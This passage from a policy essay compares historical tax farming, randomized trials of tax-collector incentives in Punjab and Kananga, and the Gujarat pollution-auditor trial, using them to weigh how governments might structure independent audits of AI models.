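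Their evidence on standardization comes mainly from France. They count royal decrees that limited nobles' powers over land registers, courts, tolls, forced labor, and weights and measures. The number jumped after 1559, when a large outside lending scheme in Lyon failed, and again after 1661, when the finance minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert was merging the tax farms. In 1665 Colbert told the king that he planned to put the whole kingdom on one system of weights and measures.

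The timing fits, but a decree doesn't show that anything changed, and a king had other reasons to weaken the nobility. France still had very unequal salt taxes in 1789. Johnson and Koyama can explain this too, because a country that remained fragmented would have kept its syndicate. That makes the theory difficult to test with France alone, since decrees count as evidence that the syndicate encouraged standardization, but continued fragmentation is also consistent with the theory.

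The English dates also make it hard to argue that the crown dismissed its tax farmers because it could borrow elsewhere. Parliament began to guarantee loans in 1693 and the Bank of England opened in 1694, long after both takeovers. In January 1672, a few months after the customs takeover, the crown suspended repayment of much of its debt to bankers. Johnson and Koyama reply that by the end of the 1660s people could already foresee a time when the king would have other lenders, and that his borrowing needs were outgrowing what the farmers could supply. The second point seems stronger. It also means that those growing needs might have ended tax farming with little help from standardization.

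In the model, direct collection never brings in more than the syndicate does. The model can therefore explain why England could do without its tax farmers, but not why its revenue grew so much afterwards.

Standard tests might help governments as standard measures helped the English crown. If each AI auditor uses its own private tests, officials will struggle to compare the results or repeat the work. With common tests, they could check a sample themselves, replace an auditor more easily and perhaps eventually do all the auditing. Auditors who foresee this might prefer to keep their methods secret. The model also suggests that a government with many competing auditors could neglect standards, because competition seems to make them unnecessary. But the crown's need for loans pushed kings toward a single syndicate, whereas governments do not borrow from AI auditors, and nothing else in AI assurance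 matches that need.

### Why France took so long

France tried to take over its tax farms in the 1710s. John Law, a Scottish financier whom the crown had put in charge of its debts, created a central bank and appointed thirty members of the General Farm to manage direct collection. He combined redundant taxes, redrew the administrative districts and reduced minor levies on goods such as playing cards and paper. But the tax reform depended on the rest of Law's system, which collapsed in 1720 when the public lost confidence in his banknotes. The crown turned to the former farmers because nobody else seemed competent to take over, and by 1723 they were running tax collection again.

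Later ministers had even less room to act because the company had lent the crown so much. In 1780 Necker cut the number of farmers and split the tax farms into three parts. According to Johnson, Necker sold incoming commissioners the right to manage the newly separated taxes for 50 million livres and used part of the money to repay the departing farmers. Necker avoided a confrontation, but the king still could not dismiss his private managers without first repaying them. The Revolution abolished the company in 1790.

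White attributes the French delay to the crown's difficulty in monitoring employees and borrowing cheaply. An earlier draft, *France's Slow Transition from Privatized to Government-Administered Tax Collection* (White, 2001), adds that the crown could not absorb the risk of fluctuating revenue. He thinks these problems cost the crown a lot of money.

The General Farm already employed clerks and guards across France, and its partners had found ways to supervise them, so monitoring alone doesn't explain why the king couldn't hire the company's staff. But the partners supervised carefully because they would bear the losses. A minister who took over the staff would have had to find someone else to watch the supervisors, and would still have had to repay the partners' loans to the crown. The monitoring and credit explanations therefore overlap more in France than in theory.

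### Cheaper supervision or steadier taxes?

*Markets and Hierarchies in Early Modern Tax Systems* (Kiser 1994) treats tax collection as a principal-agent problem. As Coşgel and Miceli summarize this line of work, states with strong bureaucracies could monitor salaried collectors at lower cost, so they tended to use them. Better roads, records and communications would then explain why most states eventually switched to salaried collectors.

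Coşgel and Miceli agree that supervision became cheaper but think this is only part of the explanation. As economies became more complicated, estimating the tax base before leasing a tax became more expensive. Tax bases may also have become steadier as agricultural technology improved and markets became more connected, which would have made a tax farmer's ability to adjust his effort less valuable.

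A numerical version of their model shows how each change could lead to a takeover. Suppose the tax base is 8 in bad years and 12 in good ones, and a collector who spends e on effort raises 2√e times the base. In a bad year, a tax farmer spends 64 and raises 128, leaving a surplus of 64. In a good year, he spends 144 and raises 288, leaving 144. If competition forces him to hand the whole surplus to the state, the state receives an average of 104, minus the cost of estimating the base. Salaried officials make the same effort every year, and the state must also pay to supervise them.

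| | State's income from a lease | State's income from officials |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate costs 10; supervision adds 10 percent to the cost of effort | 94 | 91 |
| Supervision adds only 5 percent | 94 | 95 |
| Estimate costs 14 | 90 | 91 |
| Tax base is 10 every year | 90 | 91 |

The lease is better in the top row and worse in all the others. Only the second row involves better supervision, so a takeover alone is not evidence that the state had become good at watching its officials. To tell the explanations apart, a historian would need to know how much the state spent on inspectors and surveys in the years before each takeover, and how much receipts varied in those years.

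The order of the English takeovers doesn't fit well with the idea about steadier taxes. Excise revenue fluctuated less than customs revenue, so England should have taken over the excise first. Instead, it took over the customs first and the excise twelve years later. The quarrel with Bucknall may be enough to explain the order, but if so, chance and credit mattered more in this case than the difference between the two taxes. The argument about complicated modern economies also fits the nineteenth century better than the 1670s.

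### Did it take a revolution?

A state may benefit from taking over tax collection and still fail to do it because the people who profit from tax farming block the change. *Revolution and State Structure* (2001), by Edgar Kiser and Joshua Kane, emphasizes that revolutions can remove these people and so make a bureaucracy possible. France is the obvious example, since the General Farm defeated Turgot and d'Ormesson but not the National Assembly.

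England fits less neatly, because although the upheaval of the 1640s broke the customs farmers, farming came back within a generation, and both lasting takeovers happened through peacetime politics under a restored king. Perhaps the earlier attack weakened the farmers enough to make them easier to dismiss later. It would help to know whether the financiers of 1671 had fewer allies at court than those of 1640. Bucknall, at least, had enough influence there to win the contract, but he then lost it because of a quarrel with one minister.

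### When people stop cooperating

The justices' obstruction of the excise farmers suggests another explanation. A tax collector needs help from magistrates, witnesses and taxpayers, who may refuse if they think he keeps the money. The justices' complaint could have been an excuse, since many of them presumably had friends who brewed beer. If they meant it, they should have become more cooperative after 1683, when the money went to the Exchequer. The proclamation only ordered them to cooperate, so it doesn't show whether they did.

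In June 1748, rioters in Amsterdam and other cities in the Dutch Republic plundered the houses of tax farmers, and the province of Holland responded by abolishing its tax farms. After a temporary levy, it introduced collection by officials in 1750.

Unlike the General Farm, the Dutch tax farmers probably did not have very large profit margins, particularly in the seventeenth century, because they had to compete for short leases, according to a historian cited by Johnson and Koyama. People were apparently willing to attack private tax collectors even when competition limited the collectors' profits. The taxes fell on ordinary goods, which gave people another reason to riot. Still, a government that has to end the riots will find it easier to dismiss the collectors than to give up the revenue.

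This takeover does not fit the Johnson–Koyama model well either. Holland went from competitive leases to collection by officials without forming a syndicate, and by then it had been able to borrow cheaply for well over a century. Their paper explains why the Dutch kept auctions for so long, but not why they ended them.

Nicholas Parrillo's *Against the Profit Motive* (2013) examines a similar change in the United States, where many officials lived on fees and bounties before legislatures put them on salaries. He distinguishes fees for services people wanted from bounties for imposing something on unwilling people. Fees tended to make officials too accommodating. For example, courts that earned a fee for each new citizen had a reason not to examine applicants closely.

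Parrillo argues that bounties damaged public trust. A modern government relies on millions of people to obey rules without individual enforcement, and they are less willing to do so if they see the enforcer as an adversary who profits from their mistakes. U.S. customs officers, for example, used to receive a share of the fines and forfeitures they obtained. In the early 1870s the trading firm Phelps, Dodge paid about $271,000 to settle accusations that it had understated the value of its imports, and merchants were outraged. Congress abolished the officers' share in 1874.

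In Parrillo's explanation, unlike the economic ones, the profit motive could work exactly as intended and still fail. An official paid by bounty might collect more money from each case while making everyone else less cooperative. Testing this would require comparing voluntary payment before and after a change to salaries, with tax rates and the chance of getting caught held constant. The English and Dutch cases don't provide such a comparison.

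### A takeover that failed

The Ottoman government also relied heavily on tax farming and had many of the same reasons to take over collection. In November 1839 the new sultan, Abdülmecid, issued a reform edict that condemned tax farming as destructive. From 1840 his government sent salaried collectors, called *muhassıls*, into the provinces. They had to collect taxes while also registering people and property so the government could work out what each household should pay.

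The Ottoman government did not have enough trained people to collect taxes itself. Local notables, many of whom had profited from the old leases, obstructed the collectors, and revenue fell short. The government was also under severe financial pressure after a military defeat by Egypt, its nominal vassal, and had no foreign loans to draw on until 1854. By 1842 it had returned to tax farming.

The Ottomans had attempted a much harder job than the English. London's customs officers worked at a limited number of quays, and excise officers visited breweries, but a *muhassıl* had to tax crops across a whole district. Coşgel and Miceli point out that farm produce is expensive to measure because it varies in size and ripeness, and local units of measurement also differed. In Johnson and Koyama's terms, the gap between private and direct collection was still wide, so the state lost a great deal by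 dismissing the people who knew the villages.

Explanations based on cheaper monitoring and access to credit can both account for the government's return to tax farming, but one based on lack of legitimacy can't, because the government had to restore the practice even after the edict had publicly condemned it.

### Italy buys out its collectors

Italy is a more recent example. Until 2006, around forty private companies, most of them owned by banks, held concessions to collect overdue taxes. They had generally owed the state the full amount they were assigned to collect, whether or not people paid, which made them fairly similar to tax farmers. A 1999 reform ended that obligation. After that, they earned mostly commissions and had less to lose when they failed to collect.

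On October 1, 2006, a new public company took over Italy's tax collection. The revenue agency owned 51 percent of it and the social security institute owned the rest. The company, soon renamed Equitalia, bought out the concession holders and kept their staff. Collections rose, but the state was also giving collectors better access to taxpayers' financial information, so public ownership explains only part of the increase.

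Italy could borrow on the bond market, so it did not need its tax collectors as lenders. It also did not have to start from nothing, because it bought working companies. But state ownership evidently did little to reduce people's resentment of having their property seized. Equitalia, the state-owned collection company, became one of the most hated institutions in the country during the recession that followed. In December 2011 a letter bomb injured its director general. The government dissolved the company in 2017 and gave its work to a body attached to the revenue agency.

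### When takeovers worked

The takeovers that lasted kept much of the old collectors' organization. England's customs board consulted the farmers' practices and considered giving its seizing officers the same powers the farmers' officers had had, and Italy bought whole collection companies. The Ottoman government, by contrast, sent new men to do a new kind of assessment in places they did not know. Law's reform had experienced managers but failed because it was tied to a bank that collapsed.

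The state also had to do without the contractor's money. England managed this partly by taking over one tax at a time, so the Treasury could shift claims to the excise while it learned to run the customs. The Ottomans, in contrast, gave up their leases in many provinces at once, during a financial crisis.

Taking tax collection in-house was easier when officials could check receipts without relying on whoever collected them. Ships arriving at a port and barrels in a brewery were easier to count than a harvest. The English crown could also require bonds from its officers and have one official inspect another's work.

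Finally, a state that took over tax collection had to settle with its old contractors. Italy paid the banks for their companies, and the English crown kept paying interest on its debts to its customs farmers. France had the most experienced tax organization, with trained staff and decades of records, but its kings could not afford to repay the people who owned it.

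## Which repairs to tax farming worked?

Many states kept private tax collectors for centuries and tried to make them behave better by publishing the rules, demanding guarantors, lengthening leases and changing how collectors earned their money. For most of these repairs, the only evidence is what happened afterwards, when wars, prices and rulers were also changing. Two modern experiments, in Pakistan and the Democratic Republic of Congo, tested parts of tax farming, though not a true tax farm. They allow a fairer test because districts were chosen for the new arrangement by lottery.

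### Nero publishes the rules

In AD 58, after repeated complaints about the collectors of customs and other indirect taxes, the emperor Nero considered abolishing these taxes. According to the Roman historian Tacitus, senators dissuaded him by warning that the empire could not survive the loss of revenue and that people would next demand an end to direct taxes. Nero instead issued an edict requiring publication of the rules for each tax, which had been secret until then. Collectors could no longer revive a lapsed claim after a year. A senior judge in Rome and the governors in the provinces had to give priority to lawsuits against collectors.

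These measures addressed extraction by collectors who knew the rules better than taxpayers did. A merchant who didn't know whether the duty was 2 percent or 4 couldn't tell if he was overcharged. Once he could read the rate, he could complain, and the court had to hear him promptly. The time limit made it harder for collectors to threaten him with an old debt that he no longer had the papers to disprove.

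Tacitus says the rules held only briefly before people evaded them. An inscription from Ephesus sets out the customs law of Asia as it stood in AD 62, so people in at least one province could read their rules. But knowing the rate was of little use if the governor would not act, and Roman officials had sometimes suffered badly for opposing the tax companies. Nero's ban on levies of 2 and 2.5 percent, and on some other charges that collectors had invented, lasted longer. It was still in force when Tacitus wrote, about sixty years later. Perhaps it was easier to refuse an abolished charge than to win a lawsuit over the size of a legal one.

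The emperors also supervised collectors more closely than the senate had. They stopped farming some taxes and tightened central control over the remaining farms. *The Perils of Privatization* attributes this largely to the change from senate to emperor, because an emperor did not have to agree on a policy with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom had money in the tax companies. This explanation is plausible, but Nero was responding to complaints more than eighty years after Augustus took power, so closer supervision had not ended extraction in the taxes that private companies still collected.

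Publishing the standards for AI audits would probably help less than publishing tax rates did. A merchant could compare the posted rate with what he had paid. People whom an AI model might harm have no such evidence of their own, so someone else would have to check the evidence against the standard for them.

### Guarantors and open auctions

Ottoman tax leases in the sixteenth century usually lasted one to three years (Balla and Johnson 2009, *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France*). The tax farmer paid part of the price at the start and the rest in installments. Guarantors pledged their wealth, or themselves, as security for the installments. Officials regularly checked the tax farmer's accounts.

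Guarantors protected the treasury against default, but they may have made bad years worse for taxpayers. A tax farmer who couldn't afford a loss could either default or recover the money by illegally overcharging peasants. Guarantors made default more painful, because it would also ruin his friends and relatives, but they didn't make overcharging any harder. Checking the accounts could help only if the tax farmer wrote down what he took.

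Open auctions were supposed to prevent collusion among bidders. In sixteenth-century France, the law limited the number of investors in each farm and gave every investor unlimited liability for its debts. These rules made it expensive for a cartel to pool its money and take over. Balla and Johnson find convincing evidence that the auctions were competitive, because they drew many bids and the farms often changed hands.

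The same rules left tax farmers too small to resist a ruler who broke a lease, or to lend him much. The French and Ottoman governments both ran into severe deficits in the seventeenth century and increasingly violated their agreements with collectors. French tax farmers eventually combined into a company that could resist the king. Ottoman tax farmers couldn't easily do this, partly because inheritance law and the rules for Islamic trusts made it costly to pool capital. According to Balla and Johnson, neither the sultan nor the collectors respected their agreements during much of the eighteenth century.

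Auctions therefore curbed collusion for a time, but only while the ruler didn't need large loans from the winners. A government hiring AI auditors doesn't need loans from them, so it should find it easier to keep several in business. But it would have to choose the winning auditor itself rather than let the AI companies choose.

### Leases for life

In 1695, badly short of cash during a long war with the Habsburgs, the Ottoman government began to sell tax leases that lasted for the buyer's lifetime. In 1690–91 the sultan had borrowed about half as much as he received in revenue. The buyer of such a lease, called a *malikâne*, paid a large initial sum set at auction and then a smaller fixed amount every year.

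The official justification for longer terms was that tax farmers with short leases ruined the peasants, while someone who expected to hold a district for decades would look after it. The Roman example of the peasants' oxen supports this, since a tax farmer profited from seizing them only if someone else bore the later loss.

But many of the buyers were officials and courtiers in Istanbul, who rented their districts to local men for a few years at a time. A subtenant in his last year could still gain 50 from the oxen. The life-lease holder had a reason to prevent this, because he would lose money when he next rented out the district, but he might be weeks' travel away and know little about the place.

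The government had also given up its most useful threats, since it could not easily replace a bad farmer or raise his annual payment while he lived. Inflation reduced the value of that payment. By the mid-eighteenth century, according to Balla and Johnson, many tax farmers operated in the provinces almost independently of the government. They attribute this to decades of broken agreements, so the life lease was probably only one cause. The lease seems to have reduced squeezing where the buyer managed the district himself, while making him much harder to control.

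AI auditors with very long appointments would present a similar problem. An auditor that the company could not dismiss would have less reason to soften a report, but it could hand the work to a cheap subcontractor and still collect its fee. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by requiring IVOs to list their subcontractors when they apply for a license.

### Necker's salary and share

When Necker split up France's tax farms in 1780, he introduced contracts that paid the people managing a tax a salary plus a share of whatever they collected above a set yield. If the set yield is 100 and the managers' share is 10 percent, managers who collect 110 keep 1 on top of their salaries, whereas a tax farmer would keep the whole extra 10. Managers therefore have much less to gain from squeezing taxpayers, but the same is true of catching smugglers.

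*The Transition from Tax farming to Public Tax Collection* (Jaaidane, 2019) compares similar contracts in a model. The king cannot see what a tax farmer collects, so he investigates only if the farmer fails to pay the agreed sum, and then confiscates everything. Investigating is expensive because it may require soldiers or police. The king pays a public collector a fixed salary and a bonus, and also pays for an accounting system that shows him what the collector takes in.

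In this model, the tax farmer chooses the same tax and the same amount of policing as a king who wants only to maximize his profit. Both are higher than a benevolent ruler would choose. A public collector puts in less effort, because the king can't observe it and can punish him only up to a limit. The king also sets a lower tax when he uses a public collector. On these assumptions, paying collectors a salary and a share would make tax collection gentler, but only if the king can trust the accounts. When accounting and supervision cost too much, the king in the model does better with a tax farmer.

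Necker also had to set the yield above which the managers would earn a bonus. If they knew that a tax would easily bring in 110 and persuaded him to write 100 into the contract, they would earn the bonus without doing anything. The General Farm's partners had kept the books for decades, so they knew far more than he did about how much the taxes would bring in.

There is little evidence on whether Necker's contracts worked. They lasted only about a decade before the Revolution ended the old tax system, and there were no similar French taxes under the old contracts to compare them with. A Pakistani province has since tested a quite similar arrangement, with a comparison group.

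### Bonuses for tax collectors in Punjab

From 2011 to 2013, the government of Punjab offered some of its property tax collectors a share of what they collected above a benchmark, in addition to their salaries. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) reports the results. A lottery selected 218 of the province's 482 urban tax districts, known as circles, for one of three bonus schemes. Each circle had a team of an inspector, a clerk and a constable.

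Teams in the simplest scheme kept 20 to 40 percent of the revenue they collected above a benchmark, which was based on their circle's past collections. In the first year, the benchmark was about 13 percent below what a circle would normally have collected, so almost every team could expect to earn something. Many staff doubled their pay.

| Scheme | What decided the bonus | Total revenue in the second year, compared with the control group |
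|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Revenue above the benchmark | About 14 percent higher |
| Revenue plus | The same, adjusted for taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of tax assessments | About 10 percent higher |
| Flexible bonus | A committee's ranking on several measures, including a director's opinion | About 6 percent higher, possibly by chance |

Over two years, revenue grew by about 41 percent in circles with bonuses and 28 percent in the others. The simplest scheme earned the government a return of 35 to 51 percent on its cost, compared with 14 to 28 percent for "revenue plus". Taxpayers were no less satisfied on average. "Revenue plus" may have slightly improved their opinion of the tax department, while the committee's scheme seems to have worsened it.

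The bonuses also increased bribes. Surveyors asked owners what someone with a similar property would typically pay the collectors unofficially. Their estimates were about 594 rupees higher in circles with bonuses, roughly a third more than in the control group. Owners there also said bribes were more frequent.

Khan and colleagues explain this with a bargaining model. Suppose two owners each owe 100 in tax, and the inspector can reduce the bill to zero. For the inspector, the risk of hiding the debt is as bad as losing 30. For the first owner it is as bad as losing 20, and for the second 60, perhaps because the second has a shop that the government could seal. The inspector won't accept a bribe below 30, while the first owner will pay up to 80 and the second up to 40. If each owner splits the difference with the inspector, the bribes are 55 and 35.

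Now the government pays the inspector 30 percent of the tax he collects. He gives up 30 by hiding the debt, so he wants a bribe of at least 60.

| | First owner, no bonus | First owner, 30 percent bonus | Second owner, no bonus | Second owner, 30 percent bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least the inspector will accept | 30 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Most the owner will pay | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Bribe | 55 | 70 | 35 | None |
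| Tax paid | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In general, if hiding each unit of tax costs the owner α and the inspector β, and the bonus rate is r, they continue to collude as long as

α + β + r < 1.

A higher bonus raises the bribe until it pushes the total above 1, and then the owner pays the full tax.

The survey fits this pattern. Most owners in the circles with bonuses paid no more tax but reported higher bribes. The extra revenue came from a small number of properties that the collectors added to the tax rolls or revalued. Circles with bonuses averaged about 83 more of these properties than control circles, an increase of 86 percent. The owners of these properties paid much more tax and did not report the same rise in bribes, and their bills were accurate on average when checked against the surveyors' own measurements.

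More than half of the newly listed properties had existed before the trial began. The collectors visited their circles often and had probably known about many of them, so the government was paying partly for information its own staff already had.

This is good evidence that bonuses raised revenue and probably raised bribes too. It is weaker evidence about overcharging, the main complaint about tax farmers, because the typical property in Punjab paid too little tax to begin with. The government also had unusually good ways to check the results. Owners paid taxes into banks, the researchers compared the official figures with bank records, and surveyors could measure a building to work out what its owner owed.

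A bounty for AI auditors could have the same two effects. Some companies would fix a fault because bribing the auditor to hide it had become too expensive, while others would pay a larger bribe. Unlike a second property survey, a second audit of an AI model might not reveal what the first auditor left out.

### City chiefs in the Congo

Rulers also chose tax farmers for what they knew about a place. *Local Elites as State Capacity* (Balán, Bergeron and colleagues, 2022) tested the value of this knowledge in Kananga, a Congolese city of over a million people. In 2018 the provincial government randomly assigned the city's 356 neighborhoods to different kinds of property tax collector. In some, the tax ministry sent agents door to door, and in others the neighborhood's chief collected the tax. City chiefs are prominent residents who settle disputes and organize work on roads and other shared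 facilities.

Chiefs and state agents received the same training, charged the same tax and earned pay in proportion to what they deposited in the government's account. The trial therefore changed who collected the tax and kept the contract the same, which is rarely possible in historical comparisons. It didn't compare tax farming with salaries. Most owners owed about $2 or $9 a year, in a city where the average household earned $106 a month.

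Chiefs persuaded 9.5 percent of owners to pay, compared with 6.3 percent for state agents, and raised 44 percent more revenue. Balán and colleagues also found chiefs about 53 percent more cost-effective, but around 2 percentage points more likely to take bribes. The researchers calculate that the government should prefer its own agents only if it considers a dollar of bribes at least 15 times as bad as a dollar of net revenue is good.

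The other side effects were fairly mild. Chiefs assessed properties more accurately and were more likely to exempt elderly and disabled people, as the law required. They didn't reduce trust in the government or demand more unpaid labor. However, all the extra taxpayers they brought in owned cheaper houses, so the tax fell more heavily on people with modest homes. But these people did not seem to have lower incomes than other taxpayers.

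A third group of neighborhoods helps explain why the chiefs did better. Before collecting there, state agents spent half a day going through the property list line by line with the chief, who told them which households were able and willing to pay. This raised the share of owners who paid by 2.2 percentage points, about two thirds of the gain from using chiefs as collectors. Chiefs collected no more than state agents during the first round of visits, when all collectors had to go from house to house in order, so their advantage evidently came from knowing which households to revisit rather than from being more persuasive.

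Chiefs who knew their neighbors well also gave more useful advice. State agents improved their results more after consulting chiefs who scored higher on a short quiz about local households.

Kananga's government could get much of the benefit of local knowledge without handing over tax collection. This suggests that government testers could ask private specialists where an AI model is most likely to fail, then do the testing themselves. That option is easy to overlook in arguments about whether private firms or officials should do audits. The specialists would need a reason to be frank, because they might hold back if the model's developer pays them for other work.

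Balán and colleagues recommend using chiefs as a short-term measure in very weak states, not as a substitute for building up the tax administration. *Reading list* (Bergeron 2024) includes two later papers that draw on the same 2018 campaign. One studies randomly varied tax rates and the other studies the random assignment of individual collectors, so neither is a new test of private collection.

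### American debt collectors

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has hired private firms to pursue overdue taxes three times. It ended the programs of 1996–97 and 2006–09 after both lost money, according to Business Insider's *The IRS just blew millions of dollars on a project*. Complaints of harassment and the IRS's view that its own staff could do the work more cheaply also contributed to the 2009 closure (Accounting Today's *Private debt collectors recovered fraction of tax debts*). Congress revived the idea in 2015, and the third program began in April 2017.

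These firms have much less power than tax farmers did. *The Internal Revenue Service's Private Tax Debt Collection Program* (2022) describes a rule that let the IRS use private collectors only to find and contact people who were not disputing their debts, and to arrange payment. The firms earn commissions, so they have a reason to press for money, but unlike tax farmers, they don't owe the government a lease price if they recover nothing.

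The third program also started badly. In fiscal year 2017 it cost $20 million and recovered $6.7 million, much of it from people with low incomes. In 2019 Congress exempted taxpayers who lived mainly on certain disability benefits or whose income was no more than twice the poverty level. It also let the IRS assign debts sooner. *Fiscal Year 2025 Biannual Independent Assessment of Private Collection Agency Performance* (2024), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), gives the totals to March 2024.

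| April 2017 to March 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts assigned to private firms | $64.9 billion |
| Collected | $2.45 billion |
| Commissions | $406 million |
| Other costs | $383 million |
| Left after costs | $1.66 billion |

The firms recovered 3.8 percent of the debts by value. Their commissions averaged about 18 percent of the payments that qualified for commission. Newer debts were easier to collect. In the second contract period, 8.5 percent of taxpayers whose debts were no more than three years old when assigned paid something, compared with 2.2 percent of those with older debts. Part of the recent improvement may therefore come from assigning the firms debts that were easier to collect, rather than from improvements in their work.

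The program now makes money for the government, but without a comparison group, its totals can't show whether private firms do better than IRS staff would with the same debts. Some taxpayers would have paid anyway. Senator Chuck Grassley, who helped create the program, defended it in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley Releases New Findings Showing Success of IRS’ Private Debt Collection Program* by citing the IRS's findings on its effectiveness and on taxpayers' satisfaction. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The National Taxpayer Advocate Responds to Private Debt Collectors’ Contentions* records a dispute with an industry group that accused the advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, of misleading the public.

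The government may also have a conflict of interest. The IRS keeps part of the money the firms recover to hire its own staff for other collection work, so it might supervise the firms less strictly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that this fund had grown to over $160 million by the 2022 fiscal year without clear goals for managing it, though that finding concerns planning, not lax supervision.

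The most useful repair here may be inspection by someone outside the IRS. The inspector general checked a random sample of 100 recorded phone calls and found that the firms' staff followed the rules 97.8 percent of the time. The wider review also found faults that complaints might not have revealed. The firms had wrongly classified ten incidents in which their staff might have illegally told outsiders about someone's tax debt. In 8 of 45 cases where a payment had gone to the wrong place, the IRS had not credited it to the right account or year.

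The inspector general also found that the IRS's supervision was weak. After background checks, the IRS notified eleven of the firms' employees that it intended to deny them clearance, but it didn't readily track whether it had cut off their access to taxpayers' data. In a separate annual review, most recently *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Review of Potential Fair Tax Collection Practices Violations* (2025), TIGTA examines how the IRS handles possible abuses by its own employees and by the private firms.

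An AI regulator could copy the random sample of phone calls fairly cheaply. If auditors had to keep complete records of their tests, officials could pick some at random and check them against what the auditor reported. But an auditor who ran only easy tests and reported them accurately would still pass this check, so officials would also need to run some harder tests themselves.

### Which repairs have the best evidence?

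The table puts the repairs in order of the strength of the evidence about what they did, not of how well they turned out.

| Repair | Failure it addressed | What followed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses above a benchmark | Low effort and collusion with taxpayers | More revenue, but higher bribes | Strong: randomized trial across a province |
| Local collectors, or advice from them | The state's ignorance of taxpayers | More revenue, with slightly more bribery by chiefs | Strong: randomized trial in one city |
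| Narrow powers and outside inspection | Harassment and poor supervision | A profitable program with some breaches | Moderate: detailed official audits, no comparison group |
| Open auctions | Collusion among bidders | Real competition until rulers needed large loans | Moderate: records of bids and of changes in leaseholders |
| Supervision by emperors | Extraction, with a divided senate in charge | Probably less abuse, but complaints continued | Weak: comparison of two periods |
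| Leases for life | Short-term squeezing | Subleases and less control by the state | Weak: other causes at the same time |
| Published rules and time limits | Overcharging | Evasion, though a ban on some charges lasted | Weak: mainly one historian |
| Guarantors | Default | Unclear effect on taxpayers | Weak: contracts, not results |
| Salary plus a share (Necker) | Excessive profits | No separate result | Very weak: about a decade, no comparison |

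The position of Necker's contracts is a little unfair, since the trial in Punjab supports the basic idea behind them. But that support applies to a government with reliable receipts, and Necker depended much more on his collectors' books.

Several repairs reduced one problem but worsened another. Life leases gave the farmer a reason to protect his district but made him harder to dismiss. Punjab's bonuses exposed some collusion but made the remaining collusion more expensive for taxpayers. Guarantors reduced the risk of default but probably increased the pressure on a farmer in a bad year. The trade-off was milder in the Congolese trial, where the increase in bribes was small compared with the extra revenue.

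The repairs also differed in how much checking they required from the state. An auction or a guarantor needs relatively little, since the treasury can see whether its money has arrived. That made both attractive to states with few officials, but they protected the treasury and did little for taxpayers. Bonuses need reliable receipts, and a ban on overcharging needs courts or inspectors who will enforce it. Even the chiefs in Kananga worked with printed receipts and deposits that the government could count.

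An AI regulator that could not test models itself would be in the same position as those weaker states. It could still require auditors to post a bond, or invite several firms to bid for each contract. These measures might save money and make auditors more careful about faults that later come to light. To find faults that would otherwise stay hidden, the regulator would need its own staff to repeat some of the tests.

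## Do auditors paid by the companies they check tell the truth?

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a randomized trial compared auditors hired by factories with auditors assigned by researchers. The hired auditors often reported false readings, and the assigned auditors did so far less often. The evidence from other industries is more mixed, partly because in some of them people find out much sooner whether the checker was right.

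### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The state's High Court then required highly polluting plants to undergo outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state's pollution control board.

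*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several safeguards that already existed. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could withdraw it if they filed false reports. But plants, auditors and officials all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, yet plants reported paying an average of about $480, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

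The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual arrangement | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900, set in advance |
| Back-checks | None until a survey near the end | 20 percent of readings, without warning |
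| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, fees from $700 to $1,050 |

Staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the trial, they also visited some plants audited under the usual arrangement so the researchers could compare the two groups.

In the results for particles in chimney smoke, the usual auditors often cheated by reporting readings just under the legal limit. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but 59 percent of the back-checks were above it. They put 73 percent of plants between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19 percent. A reading just under the limit kept the plant out of trouble and probably looked more believable than a very low one.

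Across all pollutants, the usual auditors overstated the share of readings that met the limit by about 29 percentage points. Auditors under the new arrangement overstated it by about 5 points, roughly 80 percent less. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once were about 18 points less likely to report compliance under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to more honest auditors.

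Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, but the fall in air pollution was too small to be sure of. The overall fall came mostly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few control plants with extremely high readings also affected the average fall, which shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings.

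The dirtiest plants had good reason to respond, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Honest audits would probably have reduced Gujarat's air and water pollution less if the board had ignored them. The White House accord gives no official a comparable power over AI companies.

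### Which change did the work?

The trial doesn't show which part of the package mattered, because every plant in the treated group got all of it and Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor with a higher fee could keep the money and still accept a bribe. Back-checks would do little if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work, and an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the measurements would still skip some of them.

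There are some clues about the effects of the separate parts of the treatment. Reported pollution in the treated group had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. This suggests that the payments helped, although something else could have changed that year. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the usual arrangement if they had recently had a back-check at such a plant, perhaps because they had just learned that it could happen there.

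Before the trial, auditors in Gujarat already faced rotation and the loss of their certificates, but they still filed false reports. The threat of losing a certificate did little while officials had no independent readings to compare with the auditors' reports. The FRONTIER Act also relies heavily on the threat of revoking a license.

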